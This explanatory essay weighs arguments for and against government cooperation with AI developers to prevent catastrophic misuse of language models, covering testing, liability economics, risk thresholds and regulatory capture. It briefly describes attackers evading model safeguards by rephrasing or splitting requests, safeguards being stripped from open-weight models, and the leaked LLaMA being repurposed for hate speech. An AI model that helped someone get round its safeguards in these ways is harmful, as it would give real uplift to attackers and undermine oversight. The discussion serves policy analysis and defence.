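# Should governments work with AI developers to prevent rare but catastrophic misuse of language models?

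## What the question is and where it came from

Catastrophic misuse of a language model means deliberately using it to cause more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Most discussion concerns biological or chemical attacks and destructive cyberattacks. Companies build the most capable models, but governments have long been responsible for protecting the public from attacks of that size. Since 2023, officials in Britain and the United States have worked with several of these companies on testing, mostly by voluntary agreement. People disagree about whether governments should do more, less, or something else.

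### Language models and their safeguards

A large language model is a program that learns the patterns in a very large body of text and uses them to predict what comes next. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to improve its predictions. Further training on narrower material enables the model to hold a conversation, write code or explain a laboratory procedure.

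Engineers do not write these abilities in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. A company therefore finds out what its model can do largely by trying it. Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before its public release. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because nobody has yet seen what people will do with them.

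Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse, filter what users type and what the model answers, monitor accounts and ban offenders. Any one of these can fail, so developers use several together, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. Users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. An interim edition of the same review, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), reported tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts.

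Filters, monitoring and bans all depend on the model staying on computers its developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run a private copy. The developer can't recall that copy, its safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody monitors what the user asks. In an early case, Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the forum 4chan in 2023. Users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded the take-down notices. Few people propose banning open-weight models outright, because they greatly benefit researchers and smaller firms.

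Misuse requires someone who intends harm, while a malfunction can happen to a well-meaning user, as when a model invents a fact or writes faulty code. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a kind of malfunction, in which AI systems would operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The authorities can prevent misuse by stopping the person responsible, an option they don't have with a malfunction. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, a place to work and some skill, as well as a model's advice, and the authorities can intervene at any of those points.

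A model can answer a dangerous question without making anyone more dangerous, since the answer may already be in a library. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other resources they have. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. Greater uplift does not always mean greater marginal risk. A model might greatly improve a novice's laboratory work and still add little risk if hardly any novices want to kill people, or if those who do cannot get the pathogen. A small improvement for a capable and determined group could add more risk.

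### What counts as a catastrophe

The threshold of 1,000 deaths comes from the National Risk Register, the British government's published assessment of the most serious dangers facing the country. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) used the register's five levels of impact but cautioned that its placement of AI risks on them was approximate.

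| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions of pounds | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Minor | Millions | 1–8 | 1–17 |

The committee was inconsistent about whether an event had to meet both the human and the financial criteria. Its summary joins them with "and", but its chapter on risk uses "and/or". The "and/or" reading makes more sense for cyberattacks, which could do ruinous economic damage while killing few people or none.

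Very few risks are rated catastrophic. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives that rating to a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5–25 per cent, and to a national power outage, which officials think much less likely. In the previous year's register, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), large-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents were also rated catastrophic, with a lower likelihood than a pandemic. Ordinary cyberattacks are rated much less severe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an entry for an attack on a water company whose effects take months to repair, and officials rate even that "moderate", with up to 200 deaths. Each entry describes the worst plausible version of an event, after officials have set aside the highly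 unlikely extremes, so a catastrophic cyberattack would have to be far worse than the one they plan for.

Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious events over two years, and of accidents and natural hazards over five, reasoning that malicious threats change faster. A short window can make a risk look smaller than it is. A 1 per cent chance in each two-year period compounds to nearly 5 per cent over ten years.

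The register gives no such figure for AI, and so no official probability of AI-assisted mass murder. The UK Government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. The register does cover AI's effect on other events. Officials note, for instance, that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to attempt.

### The Lords inquiry and what has changed since

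The committee began its inquiry in July 2023, a month after the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models for safety research. The peers heard 41 expert witnesses and looked three years ahead. They reported on 2 February 2024. By then the government had founded the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) a year later.

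They mainly expected more of the same kinds of harm in that period, done more cheaply: phishing, terrorist propaganda, synthetic child abuse images and disinformation. They rated the likely impact as minor to moderate. They judged catastrophe unlikely within three years but did not rule it out, particularly as more capable models arrived and open ones spread. This judgement was based on testimony, not a statistical model, and is best read as the balance of informed opinion at the end of 2023.

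The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described three ways a catastrophe might happen. A model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent, although the attacker would still need some expertise, the materials and probably sophisticated facilities. More advanced models might lead to destructive cyber tools that could act semi-autonomously. A model built into the systems that run water, gas or electricity might also suddenly fail. The last is a malfunction, so the committee's "catastrophic risk" is somewhat broader than catastrophic misuse.

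The peers worried more that nobody would see such an event coming than about how likely it was. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told them that the warning signs of a pandemic were well understood, but that for AI "we do not have that spelled out for the more catastrophic versions". The committee called this an intelligence blind spot and asked the new institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an account of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the warning signs.

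The committee also asked for mandatory safety tests of "high-risk high-impact" models. The peers welcomed voluntary agreements but wrote that it would be naïve to rely on them for long. The turmoil over OpenAI's governance had just shown that the leaders a government makes a deal with can change overnight. Britain also had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. The committee could find no clear power to stop a developer that ignored official advice and released a dangerous model.

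Yet in the same report the committee criticises the government for paying too much attention to a narrow conception of AI safety and too little to commercial opportunity and near-term harm. The peers thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated and did not want them to distract ministers. They also worried that large firms might shape the rules to suit themselves. Both sides of the present argument can therefore fairly quote the committee.

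The three years end in early 2027, and models have become much better at cyber tasks in the meantime. In 2024 the committee cited research suggesting that no model could yet carry out sophisticated cyberattacks semi-autonomously. At about that time, models completed just over 10 per cent of the apprentice-level cyber tasks in the government's tests; by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed half. In spring 2026 AISI reported that a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had finished one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end. By then, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months.

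Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies found novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The developers added these safeguards without having established that the models would provide such help.

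Closed models' lead over open-weight models has shrunk, at least on cyber tasks. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, a dangerous cyber capability that first appears in a well-guarded closed model may be downloadable without dependable safeguards within a year.

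All these results show what models can do in tests. The committee's forecast was about deaths and damage, so a much more capable model does not by itself prove it wrong. It does weaken the case for applying the same reassurance to later models, since the peers tied it to the models they could foresee.

### A ladder of state involvement

"Working with developers" can mean anything from a phone call to a veto. It helps to set out the possibilities in order of how much the state can compel:

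1. Sharing threat information. Officials tell developers what attackers are attempting, and developers tell officials what they see on their own services. Galvin (2026), in *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks*, reports a call from the US National Academies for more effective sharing of this kind.
2. Testing by agreement. A developer lets government experts examine a model, often before release, and remains free to refuse or to ignore the results. AISI works on this footing with Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
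3. Required disclosure. The law obliges developers to hand over test results or report incidents, and leaves the choice of tests to them. A US executive order of October 2023 took this approach for the most powerful systems.
4. Required testing. Developers of certain models must carry out specified tests, or submit to them.
5. Power to block release. Officials can delay a model, restrict it or order its withdrawal.

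The Lords committee wanted both mandatory testing and the power to act on a bad result, including by suspending a release or ordering a recall. It had reason to ask for both, because a compulsory test yields only information if nobody can act on the result. Even a recall has limited value for an open-weight model, because a website may obey an order to take the files down, but people will still have the copies they already downloaded. Any effective intervention therefore has to come before release.

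A compulsory scheme can take less work for the state than a voluntary one. Voluntary testing takes scarce specialists, secure computers and, for some biological questions, knowledge that governments keep secret, while a disclosure law can be run by a small office that reads what companies send in. But under compulsion someone has to decide what counts as failing, which voluntary testing can avoid. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs an AI auditing firm, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that agreeing on a pass mark would be hard, and the committee expected that even defining which models to test would be difficult.

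Arguments about government involvement tend to mix three questions: whether the risk justifies public effort, whether the state can add anything to what developers already do, and what form its role should take. Answering yes to one leaves the others largely open. Someone may take the biological danger very seriously and still think that the companies know their models best and need no help from officials. Another person may think the government's knowledge of weapons is indispensable but want it to share that knowledge without imposing anything on developers.

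Each part of the question also needs different evidence. Uplift trials and forecasts of attacks help estimate the size of the risk, but they can't show whether government testers find flaws that a company's own staff would have missed. That requires comparing what each group found when both examined the same model. The choice of legal powers depends more on how firms behave when cooperation costs them money, and other dangerous industries have a longer record of this than AI does.

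Governments also can't wait until all the evidence is in. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Experience eventually settles the matter for most risks, but with catastrophic misuse, governments would get that experience only after a catastrophe had happened.

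## The theoretical case for state involvement

People who want governments involved usually argue that very large harms deserve attention even when they are unlikely. They add that firms will spend too little on preventing these harms, because most of the loss would fall on other people, and that governments have knowledge and legal powers that firms lack.

### Probability times damage

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If an attack that would kill 1,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected loss is one death a year. For an engineered pandemic that would kill ten million people, the same probability gives an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year. Both events would count as catastrophic misuse, but many everyday hazards kill far more than one person a year. An argument from expected loss alone therefore relies mostly on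 events well above the threshold of 1,000 deaths.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, sets out the safety principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can ignore it. Price was writing about human extinction, but the principle also applies to smaller disasters. Other fields already set the burden of proof according to which error would be worse. Emergency doctors investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. By the same reasoning, it should take much stronger evidence to dismiss a catastrophic risk than to justify examining it.

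Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on the probability of disasters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated one in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. But these limits are for accidents, whose rates engineers can often estimate from past failures, and nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

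We can use Price's rule to decide when to take a risk seriously, but not what to do about it. Taking a risk seriously may mean no more than paying someone to study it.

### When the worst cases dominate

When enormous losses are not much rarer than large ones, they can add just as much to the expected loss. Suppose that a loss ten times as big is only ten times less likely. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion then add as much to the expected total as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and so does each further tenfold range. The total keeps growing until something limits the possible damage. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially, as it does here.

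The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that ignorance alone can fatten the tail of a probability distribution, making extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve of unknown width s, which people estimate from n past observations and prior knowledge of strength k. A limited record can never quite rule out a very large s, and the probability of one shrinks only like 1/s^(n+k). Meanwhile, for people already close to ruin, the harm from losing a little more grows exponentially, like e^(as) for some positive a. An exponential eventually exceeds any power, so the ratio e^(as)/s^(n+k) grows without limit as s increases, however many observations there are.

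Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. In practice, it means that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no stable answer unless the analyst sets a limit on how bad outcomes can get, and the answer then depends heavily on that limit. Analysts often cut off the extreme tail because its probabilities are small and imprecise, but Weitzman objected that this amounts to setting them to zero.

The theorem applies more narrowly than its name suggests. Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, stressed that it requires both fat tails and strong risk aversion. Weitzman confined it to hazards with no known ceiling on the damage. Planners can at least estimate the maximum damage from an attack on one country's power grid, but the toll of an engineered pathogen is much harder to bound. Weitzman listed biotechnology and pandemics among a few other candidates, but he thought climate change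 more worrying than any of them and wanted each hazard judged on its own evidence. For AI misuse, the theorem is a good reason to keep the worst biological scenarios in the calculation, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar position for different reasons. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues for precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophe is possible. His first reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large a catastrophic loss remains even after it is multiplied by its probability. His second is that politicians may delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. His third is that risk, where we know the odds, differs from uncertainty, where we don't.

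Sunstein's companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm buy an "option", meaning that they spend resources now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The release of an open-weight model is irreversible in this sense, and the time and money spent on testing it beforehand buy such an option.

### Why firms spend too little

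If developers had to pay for all the harm a catastrophe caused, they would have every reason to prevent one without government involvement. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI developers impose a large one because they are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to pay for harms spread across society. Developers do spend money on safety voluntarily, but this argument implies that they will spend less than the public would want.

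Liability law is supposed to correct this by making the injurer pay. It works badly when the injurer is "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either would take everything. In the same way, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars' worth of damage.

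In Shavell's model a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would cause a loss L, society is best off when the firm minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for any accident it causes, but has assets y smaller than L, will instead minimise x + p(x)y. It therefore takes too little care, and with few enough assets it takes none. It may also enter a business it would have avoided if it had faced the whole loss.

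A hypothetical example shows how far a firm's incentive to prevent a catastrophe can fall short of society's. Suppose that misuse of a firm's model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, and that a safety measure costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The measure would cut society's expected loss from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, a saving of five times its cost. But the firm has assets of $500 billion and can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss would fall only from $0.5 billion a year to $0.25 billion. The firm declines the measure because it would cost $1 billion a year and save the firm only $0.25 billion.

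| Yearly probability before the measure | Society's yearly saving | Firm's yearly saving | Who gains from paying $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $20 billion | $1 billion | Society; the firm breaks even |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $250 million | Society only |
| 0.02% | $1 billion | $50 million | Nobody; society breaks even |
| 0.001% | $50 million | $2.5 million | Nobody |

If the annual risk is between 0.02 and 0.4 per cent, the measure is worth its cost to society but not to the firm. Below 0.02 per cent, it isn't worth its cost to society either, so the firm is right to refuse it. At a risk of 0.001 per cent, the measure would cost $950 million a year more than it saved. The expected loss would then be $100 million a year, so a cheaper measure might still be worthwhile. For example, $10 million of testing would pay for itself if it removed a tenth of the risk.

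Estimates made in good faith can easily differ by more than this. Price recalls that before the *Challenger* shuttle exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. In the example, the measure would be worth $50 billion a year using the engineers' figure and $50 million a year using the managers' figure.

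The example assumes that the firm must pay for any harm its model contributes to. Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where the firm pays only if it was careless. If a court would count the $1 billion measure as proper care, buying it frees the firm from liability altogether. Because this saves the firm its whole expected payment, it will buy the measure once the probability passes 0.2 per cent, half the earlier figure. But somebody has to tell the court what proper care is, and that is hard to know with a new technology.

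The judgment-proof problem is worse for a small developer than for one owned by a very rich parent company, provided that a court would make the parent pay. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, a firm with $2 trillion at stake would break even on the measure, and a few technology companies have market values above that.

Two other complications make private incentives weaker than the example suggests. A criminal would be the direct cause of the harm, so a court might decide that the developer owed the victims nothing. And if one firm pays for stronger safeguards, an attacker may switch to a rival's model, leaving the firm with the whole cost and the overall risk almost unchanged. A requirement on every developer would avoid the second problem, at least for the models it covered.

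### What governments know that firms don't

Estimating the risk of misuse requires knowledge from both developers and governments. A developer can test whether its model answers questions about a pathogen correctly, but it has far more trouble finding out who is trying to get hold of that pathogen, how competent they are, or which hospitals and water systems are least prepared. According to Koessler and colleagues, firms know what their models can do and how customers use them, while public authorities have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

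*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., 2024) distinguishes checking a commercial product from working out what a hostile state or group could do with a model built for the purpose. Companies have some reason to check their products but little reason to study purpose-built hostile models, since that work is unlikely to be profitable and requires threat intelligence and other classified information that they don't have.

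The law restricts secret details of weapons design, so a company cannot collect them without permission, even to test whether its model can reproduce them. Officials can authorise such tests, supply cleared staff and secure computers, and tell the developer what to fix without revealing the secrets behind the tests. Anthropic has worked with American nuclear officials in this way.

Governments can also look for misuse across competing developers. Each developer sees only its own customers' activity, so someone planning an attack might ask several companies' models a few innocent-looking questions each without any one company noticing the pattern. Competitors are reluctant to open their systems to each other. Zelikow and colleagues propose a public intermediary that would work inside the leading companies while protecting their trade secrets. Some of this coordination can happen without government,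 since the largest developers already share safety practices through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

A warning before a model is released is also more useful to a government than to its developer, because only a government can vaccinate a population or order a water company to repair its systems. Schuett, Williams and colleagues suggest in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that if officials learn a forthcoming model would strengthen criminal hackers, they could put more resources into cyber defence before it is released.

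This is a strong argument for exchanging information but a weaker one for official testing, because developers could learn some of what governments know from a briefing. Zelikow and colleagues also found, at the end of 2024, that governments lacked the technical teams and infrastructure for the most serious threat evaluations, and that private companies held most of the money, staff and expertise. They therefore argued for a partnership in which public institutes need not repeat everything a company does but must be able to judge whether the company did it well.

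### Probabilities nobody can measure

The example used a probability of 0.1 per cent to keep the arithmetic simple, but nobody knows the real figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such numbers make speculation look more precise than it is. They point out that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about an alien invasion even though nobody can prove that one won't happen.

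In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that governments have often acted on dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and climate change. When a technology carries a more than trivial chance of catastrophe, he favours "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks people can estimate a novel risk by estimating its parts from past events and multiplying those estimates together. He accepts that regulation might still be a mistake for other reasons, for instance if it blocked benefits greater than the harms.

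Tokson is right that a lack of exact odds can't justify doing nothing, since doing nothing also rests on a guess about the odds. His two methods are less convincing. Maximin takes no account of how likely the worst outcome is, so he has to limit it to risks that are more than trivial, and applying that limit requires a judgement about probability. The other method, multiplication, compounds errors. Koessler and colleagues mention splitting a biological attack into five stages, from the idea to the release. If an expert were wrong by a factor of three at every stage, always in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 243. With an estimate of 0.1 per cent, the true probability could then be anywhere between about 0.0004 per cent and 24 per cent.

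Both sides of that exchange were discussing human extinction, which has no precedent. Catastrophic misuse is somewhat easier to study, because people have attempted biological and cyber attacks before and researchers can test how much a model helps with particular steps. The least reliable part of the estimate is probably the number of capable people who will attempt an attack. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, fairly argues that a stated probability at least lets others check afterwards who was right. For an event this rare, though, that check may take decades.

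Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offer a more practical approach to this difficulty, which distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. For example, a developer might be allowed to release a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon only if it has strong filters.

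Risk thresholds concern the harm itself and make it possible to treat biological and cyber dangers consistently. If a firm fixes its limit in advance, it cannot wait to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But thresholds depend on estimates that are still highly unreliable, and a firm that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

Testers can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate how many people will attempt terrorism. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers decide what risk is tolerable, use that judgement to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Schuett and colleagues gave the US standards agency NIST the same advice, urging it not to make release depend on comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold. Developers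 had already moved in this direction. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common approach in their safety frameworks.

Capability thresholds allow people to act without agreeing on a probability, but whoever sets one still makes a judgement, perhaps unspoken, about how much danger lies beyond it. A threshold set without regard to likelihood can also be too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate judges of what level of risk is acceptable. This is a separate argument for state involvement, and it would hold even if companies were better at testing.

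A government can also use an uncertain figure by working backwards from the break-even point. In the example, it only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.02 per cent, not whether it is 0.1 or 0.05 per cent. That question is still hard to answer, but the answer matters less as the measure gets cheaper.

### Small probabilities and unlimited precaution

If a large enough disaster can justify action however unlikely it is, it can seem to justify any action. For example, Weitzman considers a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would reduce welfare to the equivalent of one-thousandth of present consumption. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, people should be willing to give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to remove that chance. Weitzman asked whether his principle, taken too literally, would freeze all progress, and admitted that he did not have the full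 answer.

The same difficulty led Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, to reject the strongest form of precaution as "literally paralyzing", because every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk. Holding back a language model might delay a vaccine or deprive defenders of a tool for finding software flaws. Testing is also risky. Zelikow and colleagues expect governments to need models built and trained for their capacity to do terrible harm, and somebody could steal one.

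Expected-loss reasoning, properly applied, has a partial defence against this. A measure's value depends on how far it reduces the probability of disaster, so one that does nothing is worthless however terrible the disaster. In the example, if the $1 billion programme removed only 5 per cent of the risk, it would save society $500 million a year, less than it costs, and society should refuse it. The calculation must also include the harms the precaution causes, including unlikely but very bad ones. There must also be some evidence that the danger is real. For AI misuse, we can describe how a model's help could lead to an attack, whereas no one can describe a comparable route to an alien invasion.

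That defence works better for modest precautions than for drastic ones. A government considering a few weeks of testing can be quite wrong about the probability without wasting much. The same error in deciding whether to ban a whole class of models could cost hundreds of billions of dollars in lost benefits.

### Whether the state would do better

Officials won't necessarily correct a market failure. Shavell included safety regulation among the remedies for judgment-proof firms, but warned that it is limited by the regulator's ability to devise suitable rules. Even a firm that obeys the rules doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains, so it may stay in a business whose costs to society exceed its benefits.

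The state has one advantage in its incentives. If the firm in the example went bankrupt after the disaster, $9.5 trillion of losses would remain unpaid, much of which would fall on taxpayers and the public that governments are supposed to protect. A government that fully accounted for these losses would want the safety measure.

The people who decide for a government, however, pay for prevention now and may leave office long before it makes a difference, as Sunstein argues about political delay. A minister who served for five years and ignored a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would have a 99.5 per cent chance of leaving before anything happened. Like the firm, the minister would bear only a small part of the loss. Shavell thought the imperfections of each remedy favoured using several together, though he did not try to work out which ones.

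## The theoretical case against state involvement

Opponents of state involvement tend to argue that the model is the wrong place to stop an attack, or that officials would neglect worse problems and do a bad job of preventing misuse. Few claim that AI-assisted attacks are impossible. If correct, some of their objections would rule out any government role, while others would rule out only particular arrangements.

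### Small added risk and better defences elsewhere

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that a request is often harmful only because of its context, which the model can't see. A criminal planning to trick a company's employee by email might ask a model to write a persuasive message based on the employee's public posts. A marketing department might ask for the same thing, so a model strict enough to refuse the criminal would be useless to the marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on AI catastrophe.

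Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, where an attack reaches its target or the attacker needs supplies. Email filters and browser warnings stop phishing however the criminal wrote the message. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and this works whether the buyer learned from a model, a website or a colleague. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting models can hurt defenders, who use them to find flaws in their own software before criminals do.

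This argument is less convincing for biology than for phishing. Someone who asks for help growing a particular pathogen reveals more about their purpose than someone who asks for a persuasive email, although vaccine researchers ask for the same help.

Opponents also say that models add little to the risk that already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to check this for open-weight models. An analyst identifies a specific threat and works out how serious it is and how well existing defences handle it without the model. The analyst then assesses what the model adds and how hard it would be to defend against the addition. The paper compared earlier research with this framework and concluded that the research was insufficient to establish how much risk open-weight models add for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.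 It did not find that the added risk is small, although people sometimes cite it as though it had.

A model's marginal risk also depends on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1 per cent without AI, and that each of ten successive models raises it by a tenth of its previous level. Each model looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but after the tenth the chance is about 0.26 per cent, more than two and a half times the original. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

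Some companies go further and compare themselves with their rivals. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework allows this kind of comparison to justify releasing a model. The reasoning makes sense for a single company, which achieves little by withholding what people can already get elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, none of them is responsible for the total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this risk could then rise without anyone noticing, partly because the companies share no baseline. A government could set one, so the marginal-risk argument leaves a role for the state.

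The argument for downstream defences is stronger, but it is compatible with early testing. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can learn from early testing what to prepare for during that time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats such preparations as a complement to controls on models.

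In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens companies that did not cause them, and it bypasses the normal process of making laws. They do not consider voluntary pre-deployment evaluations very extraordinary by this standard, and they think such evaluations, done well, could give defenders more time. They oppose licensing and bans. Much of the downstream work they recommend, such as securing hospitals and power grids, would also need public money or legislation.

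*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns against making research on marginal risk a precondition for government action. Outsiders also can't easily measure how much risk an unreleased model adds unless its developer gives them access, so a testing agreement is one way to get the evidence that sceptics might ask for before the government acts.

### Harms that are already happening

Governments have limited money and few AI specialists, which they could use against harms people already suffer, such as discrimination, fraud and fake sexual images. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, systemic harms such as inequality and the decline of the free press will matter far more than catastrophic ones. Some critics also suspect AI companies' motives. According to an essay in Undark, it is much easier for these companies to warn about a hypothetical threat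 than to deal with the damage their products already do.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants remained much more worried about problems such as bias and job losses than about catastrophe.

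The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, but not about government budgets. A minister who cares equally about two problems may still have only one team of engineers to work on them. The experiments also concerned threats to humanity's survival, and people may react differently to warnings about terrorism.

The objection is strongest for disasters near the threshold of 1,000 deaths, where the expected loss may be only about one life a year, and weaker for an engineered pandemic. It is also weaker where the same work helps prevent both catastrophic and ordinary misuse, since learning how models help hackers is also useful against ordinary ransomware.

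Governments can pass new laws on present harms before the argument about catastrophe is settled. A review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against new safety laws does not apply to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. Their ranking of the risks is therefore a reason to limit spending on catastrophic misuse and to compare it with the alternatives. It would rule out a small testing programme only if that programme took people or money from something more valuable.

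### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. A rule may be worth millions to a few firms while costing each member of the public a few pence, so the firms have reason to lobby for it and hardly anyone has reason to lobby against it. One of his examples was American aviation, where the regulator had not allowed any new major airlines since it was created in 1938.

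AI safety rules could protect large companies from competition even if everyone involved meant well. A compulsory test costing $10 million would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on a model, but it could put a start-up with $20 million in the bank out of business. The large company might sincerely believe the test was necessary, but it would still benefit from it.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It said that officials without technical knowledge might come to rely on a small group of private experts, or that a dominant view might go unchallenged because everyone involved shared it. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and so had its own interest in light regulation, warned the committee about a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of danger. Companies that favour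 closed models and companies that favour open ones had both formed organisations to argue their case.

The committee gave a British example of how hard it is to avoid conflicts of interest. The chair of the new AI Safety Institute had previously invested in businesses directly connected with its work. The peers found no suggestion that this had influenced government policy, and they praised the chair's willingness to take the job. They still wanted more public information about how the government was handling such conflicts, including a statement within six months of an appointment that the necessary steps were complete.

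Stigler's theory applies much more directly to a licensing authority than to a body that only tests models, because a tester with no power over release cannot keep a competitor out of the market. Under voluntary agreements, however, a company that dislikes a tester's findings can refuse it access to the next model, so testers may soften their criticism without anyone asking them to.

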